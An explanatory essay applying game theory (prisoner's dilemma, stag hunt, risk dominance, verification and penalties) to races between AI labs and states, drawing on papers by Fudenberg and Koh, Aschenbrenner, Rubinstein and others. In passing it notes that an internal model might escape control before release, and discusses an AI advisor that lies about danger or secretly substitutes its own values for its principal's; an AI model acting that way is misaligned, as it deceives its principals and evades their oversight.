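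For equal rivals, that figure of 1.6 falls to 0.8 if either the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7 or uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But one state always wins in their formulas, so the variable measures how much luck affects who wins. Cutting corners helps a state less when luck matters more. They acknowledge that each state chooses only once, so the lead never changes during the game.

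### How far AI has run ahead of safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the capability frontier, the higher of the two firms' capabilities, is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard, the rate at which the disaster strikes, may rise with the distance between the frontier and the threshold.

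A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, following the safety threshold at speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without danger. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, so two firms tied at the threshold earn more by pacing only if the hazard is larger than that. Because the hazard may change along the way, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would give endless racing the same value.

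The second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race no matter what. A leader that slows to speed g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, but it keeps the frontier at the threshold and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress lowers the leader's profit by the same amount either way, so β drops out. When the hazard exceeds this cutoff, the leader prefers to slow down for a while even though its rival does not.

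For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The values below are per unit of initial profit, for firms that start level on the safety threshold, with the discount rate of 3 from Fudenberg and Koh's example.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria | Closest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing | Stag hunt |
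| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing | Harmony |

Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more from joint racing than from joint pacing, so the game is a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. The public might still want them to pace, since a disaster in the model costs the firms only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider losses into account.

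Between the cutoffs both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm is at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but the firm races because of it. If the rival were willing to pace once it had caught up, slowing down would be the better choice.

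Delay can turn this stag hunt into a deadlock. Suppose the two firms are level and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. A pause does not make existing systems safe, so the firms remain exposed until safety catches up. If they have been racing above the threshold for less than about 0.12 units of time, both prefer to stop and wait. After that, both prefer to keep racing, even if each is certain the other would stop. The model's time units are arbitrary, but at its discount rate a delay of that length reduces the value of a future payment by about 30 percent.

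Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4, pacing sacrifices less growth, so the cutoffs halve to 0.25 and 0.5. Two firms facing a constant hazard of 0.4 would then move from a deadlock to a stag hunt. These results assume that the firms know where the safety threshold lies and how dangerous it is to cross, but real developers can only guess at both.

### Hidden models

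AI companies usually have internal models that are stronger than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this gap by assuming that a new model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a deployment lag, L. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race unseen for a time L. When its rival finds out, the cheater is L(1 − g) ahead, and the rival cannot catch up because both firms then race at the same maximum speed.

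With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. If the rival noticed cheating at once, the cheater would get only the value of mutual racing, 0.345. The payoff from cheating rises with the lag L and passes 0.400 at a critical lag L* of about 0.61, beyond which no equilibrium sustains joint pacing. With a milder hazard of 0.6, L* is only about 0.09. When the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can survive any lag, because a secret lead is no longer worth the danger.

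When the lag exceeds L*, both firms still earn more from mutual pacing than from mutual racing, but each earns even more by racing in secret while the other paces. T now exceeds R, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps. An honest advisor cannot recommend pacing based only on a promise, but it can recommend an arrangement that shortens the lag for both sides. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs, such as those from the research organization METR.

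The weakest part of this result is its assumption that an unreleased model earns nothing and endangers nobody. A company that uses an internal model to write the code for the next one benefits long before release, which makes a secret lead more valuable. An internal model can also escape control before release, which makes cheating more dangerous for the cheater. The two errors shift L* in opposite directions.

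Secrecy can prolong a race by hiding that a firm has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop permanently, with disaster possible only while the leader is still advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never advances beyond a certain point, because either firm can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is delayed, the firm that stops first stands still while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there are equilibria in which both race until disaster is certain.

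Better monitoring does not always help in that model. Each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a partial improvement in monitoring can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a larger improvement restores it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the danger for a different reason. The teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn to cut corners but not to punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

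Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers complete openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a danger that it bears in full, so labs slow down to the pace they would choose together. In a scenario with three labs, moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months under racing and 69 months under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast, because Gan took the racing speed and the 75 percent from an existing scenario and adjusted the model to fit them. Gan also notes that publication takes time in practice, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what labs publish.

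### When someone is about to deploy

Pacing depends on rivals being able to respond later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* examines the end of a race to AGI, when each side must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so. Because a misaligned AI harms both sides equally, the expected harm from catastrophe lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whether it leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two.

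Suppose the first to deploy has to invest 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, a catastrophe means a loss of 9 for each side, and the follower gets no share of the prize. Deploying first is better than coming second if the AI is worth more than 1.25, but better than nobody deploying only if it is worth more than 3.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the AI is worth 2, the leader expects −1.2 and the follower −1.8, so each side rushes to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither did. If the loss from a catastrophe were 99, the lower limit would stay at 1.25 and the upper limit would rise to 26.

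The paper concludes that a larger catastrophe does not deter the race. In the four payoffs, however, fear begins at 1.25 and greed at 3.5. Between those values, a player would hold back if it were sure that its rival would never deploy, so the suicide region is a stag hunt. A larger catastrophe widens this region by removing greed from cases that were prisoner's dilemmas. The pessimistic conclusion depends on treating the rival's acceleration as the default. The paper draws this contrast with Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries choose before the race has started. The best equilibrium still exists late in a race, but the players have less time to reach it and less reason to believe they can.

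A state has more reason to rush if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 9, the difference adds 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to the value of deploying first, and the prize needed to make the state rush falls from 1.25 to 0.125. The paper calls this the "savior premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who worry most about disaster may have the strongest reason to hurry. Both sides can believe that their own AI is safer, although at most one can be right.

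The effect of monitoring also depends on the stage of the race. The leader can spend time on safety while monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy, but once it shows that a rival is nearly ready, the side that is behind may launch an unsafe system in self-defense. This conflicts with the favorable view of transparency in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where cheating starts a long race and the cheater loses future profits. After a decisive deployment there may be no future profits to lose. Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to rush, and in the example the suicide region closes if the follower keeps about 39 percent.

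### More competitors

Adding firms can change the game even if no firm changes its view of the prize or the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Below a critical market size, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms. Above it, the value is negative and all the firms would be better off calling off the race, but they race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

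The same article reports that a firm that credibly commits to slower and safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the winner's prize is more than 3 times the value each lab keeps without winning. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up, as a driver in chicken does when the other car swerves. In Gan's main scenario the ratio is exactly 3, so the others do not react to a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. One lab's restraint therefore reduces the danger much less than a rule for all three.

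## Prisoner's dilemma: why accurate advice still says race

In a prisoner's dilemma, an honest advisor recommends racing even though it knows that both players would be better off if neither raced. The earlier example with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe shows why. Suppose the principal is a government deciding whether to build superintelligent AI, and a rival government faces the same decision and payoffs. Racing alone is worth 0.5 (T), mutual restraint 0 (R), mutual racing −0.45 (P) and holding back alone −1.4 (S).

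### The same advice for every belief about the rival

| Chance that the rival holds back | Expected payoff from racing | Expected payoff from holding back | Gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.31 | −0.28 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.12 | −0.56 | 0.68 |
| 40% | −0.07 | −0.84 | 0.77 |
| 20% | −0.26 | −1.12 | 0.86 |
| 0% | −0.45 | −1.40 | 0.95 |

Racing is better than restraint by at least 0.5 in every row. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will hold back, and then its spies bring proof that the rival has shut down its program. The government's expected payoff rises from −0.26 to 0.50, but the advisor still recommends racing. Information about the rival therefore has no value for choosing between racing and restraint, but information about the danger is very valuable because the game becomes a stag hunt when the risk exceeds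 10 percent.

An advisor willing to lie to make the principal hold back would have to exaggerate the danger, because exaggerating the rival's good faith would not change the principal's choice. If the principal then held back while the rival raced, the lie would lower the principal's payoff by 0.95.

The table assumes that the principal's choice has no effect on the rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this, arguing that a country that races convinces its opponents that they must race too, and that opponents are much less likely to race against a country that refrains. If racing makes the rival certain to race, then racing is worth −0.45, and holding back is better if it makes the rival hold back with a probability above 68 percent. But a rival with the same payoffs gains 0.5 by racing once it sees the principal stop. A rival will hold back only if it fears later retaliation or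 is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Setting an example can work on a rival that has misjudged its own incentives, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that racing changes opponents' perceptions than that it changes their real incentives.

### What the advisor can say besides "race"

Besides naming the best move, the advisor can truthfully say that mutual restraint would raise both sides' payoffs from −0.45 to 0. But the principal controls only its own move, and neither move can bring about that gain on its own. If it learns nothing else, it will keep racing and regret that it has to. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect attempts to agree on a careful pace to fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

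The advisor can also say which agreements, penalties or inspections would change the payoffs. Only this advice can help the principal escape the dilemma, because changing the payoffs can make a different move the best one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) took this approach when they asked for tools for pacing instead of asking their own companies to slow down. One signatory added that this works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. RAND's strategy for the United States, summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), also includes building technology to verify possible agreements.

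Verification is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is still the principal's best move even when inspectors confirm that the rival has stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that enforcement, unlike verification, changes the payoffs by penalizing whoever breaks the agreement. They think that enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond even to small violations, and they find few concrete proposals for it beyond economic sanctions. Enforcement still needs inspectors, because cheating has to be detected before it can be punished.

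A law can change the payoffs for every company in a country at once. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation to require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the labs, and to limit the speed of AI development. Such a law could end a prisoner's dilemma among American labs, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

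Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race no matter what. If China faces a prisoner's dilemma, the pause alone will not persuade it to stop, so the deal will have to include penalties or rewards.

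### How large a penalty must be

Racing against a rival that holds back gains the principal 0.5, so a penalty for doing so must exceed 0.5 to remove the incentive. A penalty of 0.6 lowers T from 0.5 to −0.1 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The order is then R (0), T (−0.1), P (−0.45), S (−1.4), which is a stag hunt. Winning the race with the AI under control is worth 1, so the penalty must be more than half the value of that win.

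The penalty needed to deter cheating shrinks as the risk of catastrophe grows, because the cheater also bears that risk. The penalty must exceed 0.9 when the risk is 1 percent, but only 0.2 when it is 8 percent. At 10 percent, there is no temptation to cheat even without a penalty.

If inspectors might miss the cheating, the penalty has to be larger. It can be smaller if they catch the cheater in time to stop its project, because the cheater then also loses its chance of winning.

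| Chance of catching the cheater | Penalty must exceed, if the project continues | Penalty must exceed, if inspectors stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 2 | 1.5 |

Stopping the project has another advantage. A state that wins a decisive military lead can refuse any penalty, so threatening to punish it afterward may not deter anyone.

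A penalty just above the minimum creates a fragile stag hunt. At 0.6, the principal should hold back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that its rival will too. Lowering that threshold to 50 percent would take a penalty of 1.45. A reward of more than 0.5 for mutual restraint would also remove the temptation to race when the rival holds back, but the parties would have to keep providing it for as long as the agreement held, whereas a penalty that deters racing never has to be imposed.

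A government that regulates several companies can also punish all of them when they all race. If it punishes every racer, a penalty between 0.5 and 0.95 makes the game a stag hunt, and a larger one makes restraint the best choice whatever the others do. This is harder for two rival states, because once both have broken their treaty, neither is likely to enforce it.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, thinks AI companies already face a strong enough penalty. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sacks replied that companies afraid of their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as adding that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Liability falls on a company whether or not its competitors race, so if it were large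 enough, each company would slow down on its own. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so liability may deter it from causing damage it could pay for but adds little deterrence against a catastrophe that would cost many times its value.

Countries can enforce an agreement without a court by threatening to retaliate. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose their pace in repeated rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose the payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (T = 7, R = 6, P = 5), there are no profits before AGI arrives, and each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country that breaks the agreement expects 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, which is less than the 6 it gets by keeping it. If the chance is 60 percent, it expects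 6.2 and breaks the agreement. The threat stops working once the chance reaches 50 percent, so it fails when AGI is close. If both countries know when the chance will reach that level, the threat can fail even earlier, since neither has much reason to protect an agreement that is about to collapse.

### The case that the AI race has this form

The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument supports all three inequalities of a prisoner's dilemma.

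Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might let the leader find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. Such a large prize for the winner supports T > R.

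Losing would be terrible because a dictator with superintelligence could make the regime permanent, using robotic police and soldiers that never rebel. Aschenbrenner thinks China could build superintelligence first, because it can build power plants faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. The danger of losing supports ranking mutual racing above restraint while the other side races (P > S). Mutual racing is also bad, because two countries in a close race would have no time for safety, and even a narrow victory would probably be pyrrhic. Mutual restraint is therefore better than mutual racing (R > P).

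Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" and explains why arms control worked better for nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. An agreement to have almost none would have been unstable, because a small hidden program could have given one side a huge advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks AI resembles the case with almost no warheads if a lead of a few months is decisive.

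The argument is weakest where it infers T > R from the size of the prize, because T also depends on the danger to the cheater. Aschenbrenner warns of extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, and says the leader might have to stop for six months to deal with them. A country running a secret crash program would face the same risks and could hardly stop for that long. If the danger is great enough, cheating hurts the cheater, and the treaty only has to reassure each side that the other understands this. Aschenbrenner answers that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that military and economic dominance is at stake. That is plausible, but it does not show whether the danger or the prize will matter more to them.

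Aschenbrenner wants the race to end in a deal with China. In his plan, the United States would build a lead of perhaps two years, spend part of it on safety and offer the deal once its victory is certain. China would get a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. This plan would also change the payoffs, since a rival with no chance of winning has little to gain by racing. The danger comes before the deal, while a lagging country can still stop the leader. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike in that period.

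Politicians usually make a simpler argument. Garekar reports that Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the companies' warnings a hoax. If the risk were zero, mutual racing and mutual restraint would both be worth 0 in the example, and there would be no dilemma. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson argued the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. That follows only if China keeps going. Axios reports that about a third of US wealth is in stocks that depend on AI. This makes restraint costly even if everybody stops. If stopping lowered each side's payoff by 0.5, R would fall below P and the game would be a deadlock.

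### A principal who cares about other people

The payoffs in the example are for a government that counts only its own gains and losses. Suppose it also cares about the people of the rival country, and gives the rival's payoff half the weight of its own. Racing alone raises its own payoff by 0.5 but lowers the rival's by 1.4, so T becomes 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. R stays at 0, P becomes −0.68 and S becomes −1.15. The game is now a stag hunt, and the advisor recommends restraint if the rival is likely enough to hold back. Any weight between 36 and 100 percent makes the game a stag hunt.

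Concern for descendants can do the same. A government that thinks only of people alive today may consider catastrophe 9 times as bad as victory is good. If it also counts the generations that would never be born, it may put that ratio at 30. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a ratio of 30 makes racing alone worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55. The temptation to race alone disappears once the ratio passes 19.

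The advisor gives different advice because its principal wants something different, while its honesty and the facts about the technology and the rival are unchanged. Payoffs cover everything a player cares about, so racing is still dominant if T > R and P > S hold after the player has counted the effects on strangers and descendants. If they don't hold, the player was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who objects that people ought to care more about others is therefore arguing for different payoffs, and hasn't shown that racing is a mistake for a player with the original ones. The advisor may describe what a race would do to other people and ask whether the principal minds. But if it secretly adds its own concern for them to the calculation, it no longer serves its principal.

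Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that someone who cares about the whole world might still want a particular country to race, if its victory would be much better for everyone than its rival's. Aschenbrenner's case is partly of this kind, since it concerns freedom and democracy as well as American security. Someone who holds this view has more reason to fear holding back, because defeat would also be worse for strangers. That fear doesn't arise for someone who thinks either winner would use the technology about equally well. A reader commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* made the related point that a rival who shares many of your values would preserve most of them after winning.

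If only one government gives weight to the other's people, its rival still faces a prisoner's dilemma and races. The first government then does best to race too, as long as it gives its own people more weight than its rival's people.

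## Stag hunt: advice that depends on trust

In a stag hunt, the advisor must estimate how likely the rival is to stop before it can recommend a move. In the earlier example with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, where T is −1, R is 0, P is −1.8 and S is −2.6, a government is 1 point better off stopping than racing if it is certain its rival will stop, and 0.8 points better off racing if it is certain its rival will race.

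### The belief threshold

Setting the gain from racing, p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S), to zero and solving for p gives the *belief threshold*, the probability of restraint by the rival at which a player is indifferent between the two moves:

p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

The player should hold back if it thinks the probability that the rival will hold back is above p*, and race otherwise. In the example, p* is 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44 percent. The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, in the order that its text requires, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so p* is 1 / (1 + 8) = 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, an honest advisor would recommend restraint even if it thought the rival would probably race, as long as it put the chance of the rival's restraint above 1/9.

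That low figure comes from Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers. In the prize-and-risk model behind the example's payoffs, the formula simplifies to p* = (1 − q)W / (q|D|) when losing is as bad as winning is good. The table applies it to a catastrophe 9 times as bad as victory is good.

| Risk of catastrophe (q) | Belief threshold (p*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
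| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

Two governments can therefore both be in a stag hunt and need very different amounts of trust. At a risk of 12 percent, a government should race unless it is at least 81 percent sure that its rival won't. The required confidence falls to 1/9 if the risk is 50 percent, or if the risk is about 8 percent and catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good.

### How good verification has to be

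Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make restraint possible, because p* is always below 1 and falls as the difference between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing (R − P) widens. The first reason is correct, but the second is wrong because R − P does not appear in the formula. If P and S in their matrix both fell by 5, R − P would grow from 9 to 14 and p* would still be 1/9.

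The threshold falls when racing alone becomes less attractive or holding back alone becomes less harmful. A government that could restart its own program quickly would lose less if its rival cheated. If this raised S from −2.6 to −2.2 in the example, p* would drop from 44 to 29 percent.

How reliably inspectors must detect cheating also depends on the initial level of trust. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 30 percent chance of keeping an agreement. Inspectors catch a secret program with probability d and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government's confidence rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − d)). The table shows how large d must be for a clean inspection to raise confidence to the threshold.

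| Confidence before inspection | *The Manhattan Trap* (p* = 11%) | 20% risk (p* = 44%) | 12% risk (p* = 81%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 86% | 97% |
| 30% | None needed | 46% | 90% |
| 50% | None needed | None needed | 77% |

In the middle row, inspectors who miss half of all secret programs would be good enough at a risk of 20 percent, but not at 12 percent. Both governments have to reach their thresholds, so the inspections must be good enough for the more suspicious one.

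Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be milder for superintelligence, because building it would require huge data centers that satellites can see and that a country could keep separate from its military computing. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

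### Knowing that the other side knows

Katzke and Futerman suggest that trust might need little verification. If both states were rational and saw each other as rational, each would understand that the other had no reason to break the agreement. An advisor would then only need to report truthfully that the rival also prefers mutual restraint.

This does not follow, because a rational player in a stag hunt races if it expects its rival to race, and the rival may have the same preferences and fear. The report shows that the rival would not race against a player who has stopped, but not what the rival expects the principal to do. That expectation depends on what the rival has learned about the principal, and so on. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

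Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can be very different from an endless one. Two players want to coordinate, but only one learns which of two games they are playing. The news goes to the other over a computer network that sometimes loses messages.

The argument can be adapted to AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is either 5 percent, which makes racing dominant, or 15 percent, which makes the game a stag hunt with a threshold of 63 percent. The two cases have probabilities of 51 and 49 percent, as in the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. The scientists of one government, Northland, find out which is true. If the risk is 15 percent, Northland's computer notifies the computer of its rival, Southland, which confirms. Northland's computer then confirms the confirmation, and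 the exchange continues automatically until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost.

1. If the risk is 5 percent, Northland races.
2. If Southland receives no message, it is 99 percent sure that the risk is 5 percent and that Northland is racing, so Southland races.
3. If Northland knows that the risk is 15 percent but receives no confirmation, either its own message or Southland's reply was lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, and in that case Southland races. Northland can therefore be at most 49.75 percent confident of restraint, which is less than 63 percent, so it races.
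4. If Southland has received one message but not a second, it faces the same odds and races too, and the same reasoning applies after every later message.

The computers exchange 100 messages on average. Both governments then know that the risk is 15 percent, that the other knows it, and so on for many more levels, yet both race. If the higher risk were 20 percent instead of 15, the threshold would be 44 percent, and the 49.75 percent in the third step would exceed it. Northland could hold back as soon as it learned of the danger, and Southland as soon as it received the first message.

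Few governments would reason through a hundred steps, and Rubinstein himself described the example as paradoxical. But *Faulty Communication*, a later paper, finds that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. The practical remedy is to tell both sides publicly and at the same time. If scientists from both countries sign and present a warning together, neither government has to wait for a confirmation.

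### Risk dominance

The threshold matters in the electronic mail game because Northland is about 50 percent confident in its rival. An equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its move is best for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to make either move. The term comes from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric stag hunt, restraint is risk-dominant when p* is below one half, that is, when R − T is larger than P − S.

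At a risk of 20 percent, R − T is 1 and P − S is 0.8, so restraint is risk-dominant. At 15 percent, R − T is 0.5 and P − S is 0.85, so racing is risk-dominant. Restraint becomes risk-dominant above a risk of 2W / (2W + |D|), which is 18.2 percent when catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good. The game becomes a stag hunt at 10 percent, so between 10 and 18.2 percent both players prefer mutual restraint even though racing is the safer move.

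van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, make this tension vivid with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both would be richer if both accepted, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 percent sure of the other. They believe that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

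When players hesitate in this way, a little uncertainty about the payoffs can make the outcome predictable. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) shows that if each player observes the game with a small error, rational players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error shrinks.

To see why, suppose two governments estimate the risk of catastrophe separately and with small errors. A government whose estimate is well below 10 percent races whatever it expects its rival to do. One with an estimate just above 10 percent would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too, but there is about an even chance that the rival's estimate is lower, so this government races as well. Governments with slightly higher estimates must then allow for rivals that race at 11 percent, and the same reasoning applies to each higher estimate up to 18.2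 percent. At that point, an even chance that the rival will hold back is enough for a government to hold back too.

In the full theory, the same process also runs downward from cases where restraint is dominant. This model has no such cases short of certain catastrophe, so small errors force racing below 18.2 percent but do not force restraint above it. If a second racer added enough danger to make restraint dominant at high risk, the process would run from both ends.

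The upward process depends on errors in estimating something the two sides share. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who are tempted independently, for example when each has a 10 percent chance of coming across an unusually attractive hare. If an ordinary hare is worth 0.7 of a share in the stag, two hunters can still cooperate, because the chance that the other isn't tempted is 90 percent, which is above 70. Five hunters cannot, because the chance that none of the other four is tempted is only 66 percent.

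Laboratory evidence suggests that the threshold matters, but that behavior does not switch sharply at one half. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight experiments with 970 participants. People cooperated more often when cooperation required less confidence in the other player, and this relationship grew stronger with practice. But in games where the safe choice was risk-dominant, the share who cooperated in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the experiment. An advisor that used risk dominance to predict a rival's choice would sometimes advise against cooperating with a rival who was ready to cooperate.

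### Whether a promise carries information

Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) gives a reason to doubt that promising restraint raises a rival's confidence. In his game, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, so p* is 7/8. A player who intends to race still wants the other to hold back, because T is higher than P. So sincere and insincere players would make the same promise, and hearing it should not change anyone's belief. AI races have the same feature. In the example with a 20 percent risk, a government that intends to race gets −1 if its rival believes its promise and −1.8 if it doesn't.

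The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but expected promises to work anyway. A player who thinks its promise will be believed does best to keep it, since R is higher than T. A liar gains only compared with not being believed. Farrell added that Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker has already chosen its move when it makes the promise, but much less clear if it chooses afterward.

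*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) tested both views with 252 people in Barcelona. With Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, both players cooperated in 17 percent of cases without messages and in 86 percent when one player first sent a written statement of intent. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only 12 percent of them kept the promise. When senders in the stag hunt had to choose their move before writing the message, behavior was closer to Aumann's prediction.

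*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, supports Aumann, because most players in its experiment did not rely on promises to cooperate. Charness reports that when both players sent messages in this version of Aumann's game, 81 percent of messages promised cooperation but only 42 percent of choices were cooperative, up from 19 percent without messages.

Farrell's point about order may be the most useful one for AI. If a company is already training its next model in secret, it has made its choice, and a rival learns nothing from its promise to pause. A rival can learn something from a promise about a training run that has not begun, and more if outsiders can confirm this. Past conduct can help too. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares messages with reports of what a player did in the previous round and finds the reports more effective in games where talk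 should not be credible.

### Fear of a rival who always races

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt to explain why states that want only safety may still arm against each other. Weapons that one state buys for defense make its neighbor less secure, so the neighbor arms too. Jervis thought the problem was mildest when defense was easier than attack and when others could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with general-purpose AI, since the same system can serve an army, a hospital or a bank.

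Katja Grace has argued in several posts that the AI race resembles this situation more than a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 *Time* essay, she compared it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far side. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint and would be clumsier. That person is motivated by fear of what Bob will do, so the advisor's job is to find out what Bob is likely to do. If reaching the riches first were worth the risk of breaking the ice even when Bob walked, reassurance about Bob would not help.

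*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how little fear it can take to start an arms race. Two governments each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. Building has a cost c, which differs between governments and is known only to the government that bears it. A government that builds alone also gains a small advantage μ, and a government that doesn't build while the other does loses d, which is larger than any possible cost. So T is μ − c, R is 0, P is −c and S is −d. A government whose cost is below μ always builds, and every other government has stag hunt payoffs.

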